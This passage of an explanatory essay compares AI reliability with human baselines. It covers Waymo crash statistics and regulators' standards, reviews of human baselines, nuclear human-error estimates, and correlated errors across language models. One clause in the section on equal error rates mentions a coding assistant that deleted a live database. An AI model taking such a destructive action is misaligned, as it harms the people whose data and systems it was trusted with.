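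Vance called these numbers rough, and the figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess. More seriously, the calculation compares people's fatal mistakes with all of a machine's mistakes. Commenters on the post pointed out that drivers constantly make errors and correct most of them, and that engineers have designed roads and cars so that most of the remaining errors do no harm. A driverless car benefits from the same roads and can also correct errors.

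A fairer comparison counts the same outcome per mile for driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo's cars now injure people less often per mile than human drivers do, although their vision models very likely all err more than once in 10 billion images. Still, Vance was right that a benchmark score is a poor guide to whether a machine can drive.

### Building a human benchmark

A crash rate is crashes divided by miles, and Waymo's published method shows how many choices go into counting each. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts crashes per vehicle, so the human rate must be counted per vehicle too. In 2022 the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing robotaxis with the lower figure would overstate their danger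 relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

Crashes are also reported more fully for driverless cars than for human drivers. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until mid-2025 this included almost any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers don't tell the police about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and roughly 32% of those that injure someone.

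Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments. It also divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to account for the missing 32%. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no similar correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes the human record look slightly better than it is.

Finally, some streets are more dangerous than others. For its human benchmark, Waymo uses passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive more. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

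Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, built their benchmark differently. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. They read companies' descriptions of 736 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding damage to the car's expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% and compared those crashes with human crashes in police records, without adjusting for the ones people fail to report.

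The IIHS injury rates can be compared with Waymo's benchmark if they are also divided by 0.68. All figures in this table are for human drivers.

| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS, from police records | IIHS, divided by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

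The benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the IIHS one. They cover different years, but the main reason for the gap is probably that IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars drove. Waymo's approach is fairer if the weighting is accurate, but the weighting greatly affects the comparison. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the adjusted IIHS figure.

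### Waymo's record and who checked it

These are Waymo's results through June 2026, for all its cities together.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The method comes from two papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, about 80% below the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by six of the same seven researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes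 were 96% lower. Waymo produced and paid for both peer-reviewed studies and supplied the mileage. The figures for 271.3 million miles come from applying the same method to newer data, which anyone can download.

The IIHS study is the best outside check, though it relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The reduction in all reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this difference may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

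Insurance claims provide another check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles. Compared with only recent human-driven models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the vehicles explains very little of the difference.

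Empty cars explain more of the reduction in injuries, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crash reports from all driverless operators and found that someone was hurt in 14% of the more serious crashes involving empty cars and 44% of those involving occupied ones, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. However, Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. Most of the reduction in injuries must therefore have another cause.

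These findings don't apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a study sponsored by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hailing. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, but its rival Cruise had a far higher one. Most operators don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

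### What can be said about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than RAND's death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver.) At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

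Over 271.3 million miles, average drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. The published figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for average drivers. At most three of the crashes counted were therefore fatal. If all three were, the difference from average drivers would not be statistically significant, because average drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. If none were, the chance of average drivers matching that record would be about one in 400. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't obtain the police report, so the true number may be slightly higher.

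A 95% reduction in the most serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but the evidence is indirect. Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that only a machine would cause.

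Fault complicates the count further. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in early 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that in August 2026 a vehicle in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. A comparison of crash involvement would count this death against Waymo, just as it would count crashes against human drivers who were not at fault.

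### Construction zones and school buses

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. It was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered freeway rides, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after*). The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

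The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical test. Entering a closed lane without hitting anything also doesn't count as a crash, however dangerous the mistake was.

A low overall crash rate can hide even mistakes that cause injuries, because the cars avoid so many ordinary crashes. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where average drivers would have had about 1,024. If an unusual new fault had caused 100 more, the total would still have been 72% below the human benchmark.

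Driverless cars already have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 for average drivers. The gap was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. In most of those, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were hit. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

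Passing a stopped school bus is another mistake that most drivers know not to make. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo's cars did so illegally in Austin at least 19 times after the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Unlike one person's bad driving, a software fault can make thousands of cars repeat the same error. A recall can also correct all of them at once, which is impossible with people.

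### Average, careful or skilled

Waymo and IIHS both compare driverless cars with the average of all human driving. That average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The average is still a sensible standard for predicting the effect on public health, because robotaxis replace some bad driving as well as good. It is less suitable if robotaxis mainly replace sober professional drivers or add new traffic to the roads.

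The UK has chosen a stricter standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British law already uses almost the same phrase to define careless driving. A driver who passes a stopped school bus or enters a marked construction closure falls below this standard, however few crashes that driver has had.

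The UK standard is harder to turn into a crash rate. Police may record that a driver was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's own model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard has the same problem, so Waymo uses it in simulations and not in its crash statistics.

One such simulation followed a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, faster than its car did. The result depends on when the simulated driver starts to react. It also does not show whether a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly.

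UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It forbids these systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In situations such as another car cutting in, its guidance counts a collision as preventable if a model driver could have avoided it. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes hard, at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 19 metres before braking begins.

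Regulators can check such a rule on a test track or in simulation before anyone rides in the car, without waiting for 275 million miles of driving. But a system could pass every test and still misread a police traffic break.

Waymo's average injury-crash rate may already be lower than that of most careful drivers, though nobody has measured theirs. To match it, they would need a rate less than a fifth of the overall human rate, which would be difficult because they can't prevent every crash that someone else causes. But under the UK standard, a low crash rate would not excuse driving into a construction zone that a competent person would have recognised as closed.

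## Definitions of human-level reliability, 2022 to 2026

Waymo's cars injure people far less often than average drivers, but they may not meet the British legal standard of a "careful and competent" driver. Most claims of human-level AI are similarly ambiguous, because "human" can mean a typical member of the public, an employee on an ordinary day, a careful expert, the best of several experts, a team that checks its own work, or the whole process that a system would replace. A machine can meet some of these standards and fail others on the same test.

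### One machine and 200 letters

Imagine an insurance company that has to mark 200 customer letters as urgent or not urgent. The answer key is perfect. Members of the public make 24 errors on average, and a clerk working at normal speed makes 13. Three experts, X, Y and Z, take as long as they like and make 6, 8 and 10 errors. All three get the same two letters wrong. X and Y also share one other error, and so do Y and Z. A machine makes 7 errors, an error rate of 3.5%.

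| Standard | Errors in 200 letters | Error rate | Does the machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of the public | 24 | 12% | Yes |
| Clerk at normal speed | 13 | 6.5% | Yes |
| Average careful expert | 8 | 4% | Yes |
| Best of the three experts | 6 | 3% | No |
| The company's current process | 6 | 3% | No |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 4 | 2% | No |
| X, with Y checking | 3 | 1.5% | No |

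The majority vote is wrong only on the four letters that at least two experts got wrong. In the table, the checked pair makes only the three errors that X and Y share, on the assumption that they settle every disagreement correctly.

In the current process, the clerk passes 40 doubtful letters to Z, including nine of the clerk's 13 errors. Z gets two of the 40 wrong, which leaves six errors in total. The machine is more accurate than either the clerk or Z, but it makes seven errors alone, so replacing the whole process with it would result in one more error. The company could instead replace only the clerk. If the machine passed 40 letters to Z, including five of its seven errors, and Z again got two wrong, the total would fall to four.

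On the Switchboard calls, Microsoft's human baseline corresponds to the clerk in this table, and IBM's to the best of the three experts.

The "best of several experts" standard is less stable than it looks because it gets stricter as researchers test more people. If three experts each had a true error rate of 4%, the luckiest would make between five and six errors in 200 letters on average. With 20 such experts, the luckiest would make about three. X may therefore be no better than Y or Z, and a second test on new letters would help show whether X is.

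The test is also too small to support some of the "yes" answers. The machine made six fewer errors than the clerk, but under the paired significance test that Yadav and Bottou used for MNIST, that difference is significant only if both got at least four of the same items wrong.

### What reviews of human baselines found

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) looked at the human scores behind several well-known comparisons of people and machines. Published descriptions often left out how many people took part, how they were recruited, how much their results varied, or exactly what they had to do. Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same test items, allowing for differences such as human memory and past experience, and following normal practice in psychology, including a trial run, attention checks, and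 participants from outside the research team. The 2020 retest of ImageNet did not meet the last condition, since all five labellers were researchers on the project.

The task used to demonstrate the method involved learning a new category from one example. After quality checks, results from 134 online workers remained. Each trial showed five examples of each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth kind, and participants then sorted new images. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so they were unfamiliar to participants. Blurred reminders reduced the need to memorise them.

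| Accuracy | People, easy trials | Machine, easy trials | People, hard trials | Machine, hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds with five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Kind with one example | 95.8% | 54.4% | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The machine was wrong almost two-thirds of the time on the new kind of object, but its average on the hard trials, with all six kinds weighted equally, was 72.5%, compared with 71.7% for people. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that the machine had reached human level.

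Researchers who remove inattentive participants and avoid fatigue will underestimate the error rate at a company whose staff are often tired or distracted. Cowley and colleagues accept that fatigue may sometimes be part of what researchers want to measure.

Similar faults persist in newer work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found pervasive problems in human baselines, including small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues also note that researchers sometimes shorten the human test to save money, which makes human and model scores harder to compare.

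The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites that review and turns several of its points into requirements. Developers must describe the participants and say how much time they were given. For full credit, developers must also report the uncertainty in the human score, how they motivated participants, and how long a typical question took. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. These rules matter for safety because careless participants score low, which makes a model's dangerous abilities look greater than they are.

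STREAM covers only what developers disclose, so a report could earn full credit for an honest account of a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable differences.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues want to replace the single label "human-level" with scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

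L = −log_B(p).

B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p from the question, the results of people who had already answered it, and a description of those people. To check the method, they had the models predict the success rate of everyone who took a test from the rate in one subgroup, such as women or older people. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for using the subgroup's own rate. On international school tests in mathematics and science, the predictions were wrong by 12 to 16 points. Estimating the whole world's success rate from a sample of schoolchildren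 is a larger extrapolation than either check tested.

The scales also need more work. The estimated base was about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but close to 1 for comprehension, where people found supposedly harder questions barely more difficult.

Population scales could make claims about general abilities much clearer, but they are poorly suited to measuring reliability. If 90% of people answer a question correctly, nine people in ten may always be able to answer it and the tenth never, or everyone may slip one time in ten, and the scale does not distinguish between these cases. An error of three points is also far too large to compare error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. The world's population is also the wrong comparison for a job most people cannot do, such as reading medical scans.

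### Human error in nuclear plants

Safety engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long needed to quantify human error. In human reliability analysis, they break a job into actions and estimate the probability of an error in each. SPAR-H, a widely used method for US nuclear plants, starts with one error in 1,000 for a simple action such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Analysts then multiply this rate by factors for conditions such as stress. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe eight such factors, which typically have separate values for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance. Some factors can also lower the estimate.

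In an invented example of how much the conditions could matter, severe stress makes errors five times as likely, and a second person who checks the action misses one error in ten when calm and half under stress.

| Conditions | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Severe stress | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The human error rate for pressing the same button varies by a factor of 50. Checking by a second person is least effective in an emergency, when it is most needed, because the stress affects both people. A machine with an error rate of 0.1% would be worse than a calm operator with a checker but better than the same two people in an emergency, provided the emergency didn't change the machine's error rate.

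Estimates of human error probability are quite uncertain because data on real errors have been incomplete and poorly validated, and analysts can reach different answers for the same task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a method, IDHEAS, intended to reduce those differences, but it still relies on an expert panel's estimates of error probabilities. If the 0.1% figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a machine with that error rate might make anywhere from a third to three times as many errors as people.

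### When equal error rates are not equally reliable

Even a perfectly measured human error rate leaves out some of what makes a worker reliable. Reliability also depends on how severe the errors are (as with the coding assistant that deleted a live database), whether people can predict them, and whether anyone notices them.

Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also have similar patterns of mistakes and uncertainty. They argue that people can predict a human-like system more easily and so work with it better. If a clerk made 13 errors in 200 letters, all in the 40 longest, a supervisor could find them by rereading those 40. If a machine made 13 errors with no visible pattern, the supervisor would have to reread all 200.

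But a machine that made exactly the same mistakes as its supervisor would be useless as a second opinion. The best machine for this role would make mistakes that people can anticipate but would not make themselves. Ying and colleagues also say that copying human errors may be counterproductive in subjects with correct answers, such as mathematics.

Noticing errors can matter as much as preventing them. If two systems each get 1% of cases wrong, but staff catch 90% of the first system's errors and 50% of the second's, the second leaves five times as many errors uncorrected. Garbled answers are often less harmful than fluent, plausible wrong ones because staff are more likely to notice them.

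Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the usual practice of testing AI against people. They argue that it encourages developers to replace workers and to neglect skills such as asking questions or expressing doubt. They would rather measure how much better people do with the system than without it. One study they cite found that a more accurate system can make a human–AI team perform worse if people find its errors harder to predict. In another, people working with AI assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. They also cite research in which adding an AI teammate often reduced communication and trust.

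Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI on its own, which they consider essential in cases such as driving. They propose cheap solo tests for basic screening, simulated people for developing a system, and real participants before the system is used for anything important. Simulated people are a weak substitute for real ones because they probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. Tests with real teams would have shown the insurance company that the machine should replace the clerk but not Z. However, a team's score depends on which people took part, how well they knew the system and how hard they tried, so it has all the problems of an ordinary human baseline.

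### The same mistake in many places

If 100 insurance offices receive the same unusual letter, and each has its own clerk with an independent 1% chance of misreading it, one office gets it wrong on average. The chance that more than ten do is less than one in 100 million. If all the offices instead use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of misreading the letter and always gives the same answer, the expected number of errors is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 offices get it wrong.

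Using different systems helps only if they make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written for the same small missile-defence task. Six never failed in a million tests, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight failed at once. For example, four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers.

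*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by having AI agents from several companies write the program in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

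Voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting could do little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as most of the faulty single programs.

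Language models share errors on ordinary questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

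Some of this agreement may be harmless or misleading. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more than a third of the time, and mistakes in the answer key can make correct answers look like shared errors. Comparing models with people is therefore more informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models, including the now outdated GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although that range comes from earlier research.

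The difference has a large effect on the value of a second or third opinion. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance (the average squared size of the random error):

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

Averaging the answers of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces the error variance to 47% of its original size, while averaging the answers of three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces it only to 85%.

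A majority vote of models can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but shared errors are only part of the explanation, because the vote also gave weaker models equal weight.

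Results for software are a little better. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, a little under half the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, even though their failures are far from independent.

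### How much better than people?

There is a strong reason to demand more from a machine than from a person: copies of a machine can all make the same mistake, while a person's mistake usually affects only one office. Human baselines are also uncertain, so a safety margin makes sense because a system that appears 10% better than people may be worse. Cheap systems also tend to be given more work. If a company halves its error rate but makes ten times as many decisions, it makes five times as many mistakes, though the extra decisions may still be worth having.

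But delay also has victims. If human work in a field causes 1,000 deaths a year and an available system would cause 900, waiting five years for a much better version would result in 500 more deaths, assuming the current system could have taken over immediately without delaying the better one. People who die from human error during those years are easy to overlook because nobody can identify which of them the system would have saved.

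The argument for acting early holds only if the figure of 900 includes rare disasters. A 1% chance each year of a shared failure that kills 10,000 people would add 100 expected deaths a year and cancel the whole benefit. An ordinary test would be very unlikely to reveal such a failure, and several years of good results would not rule it out.

Introducing the system gradually limits the damage from a shared failure. If the system did a tenth of the work and a shared failure were also a tenth as large, the worst case would be 1,000 deaths instead of 10,000, and engineers could gather evidence from real use. But the system would then save at most ten lives a year instead of 100. A regulator who requires a machine to be twice as good as people before anyone uses it should count the lives lost during the wait as a drawback of that rule. A developer who wants to start now should have to show why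 a shared failure on that scale is much less likely than 1% a year.
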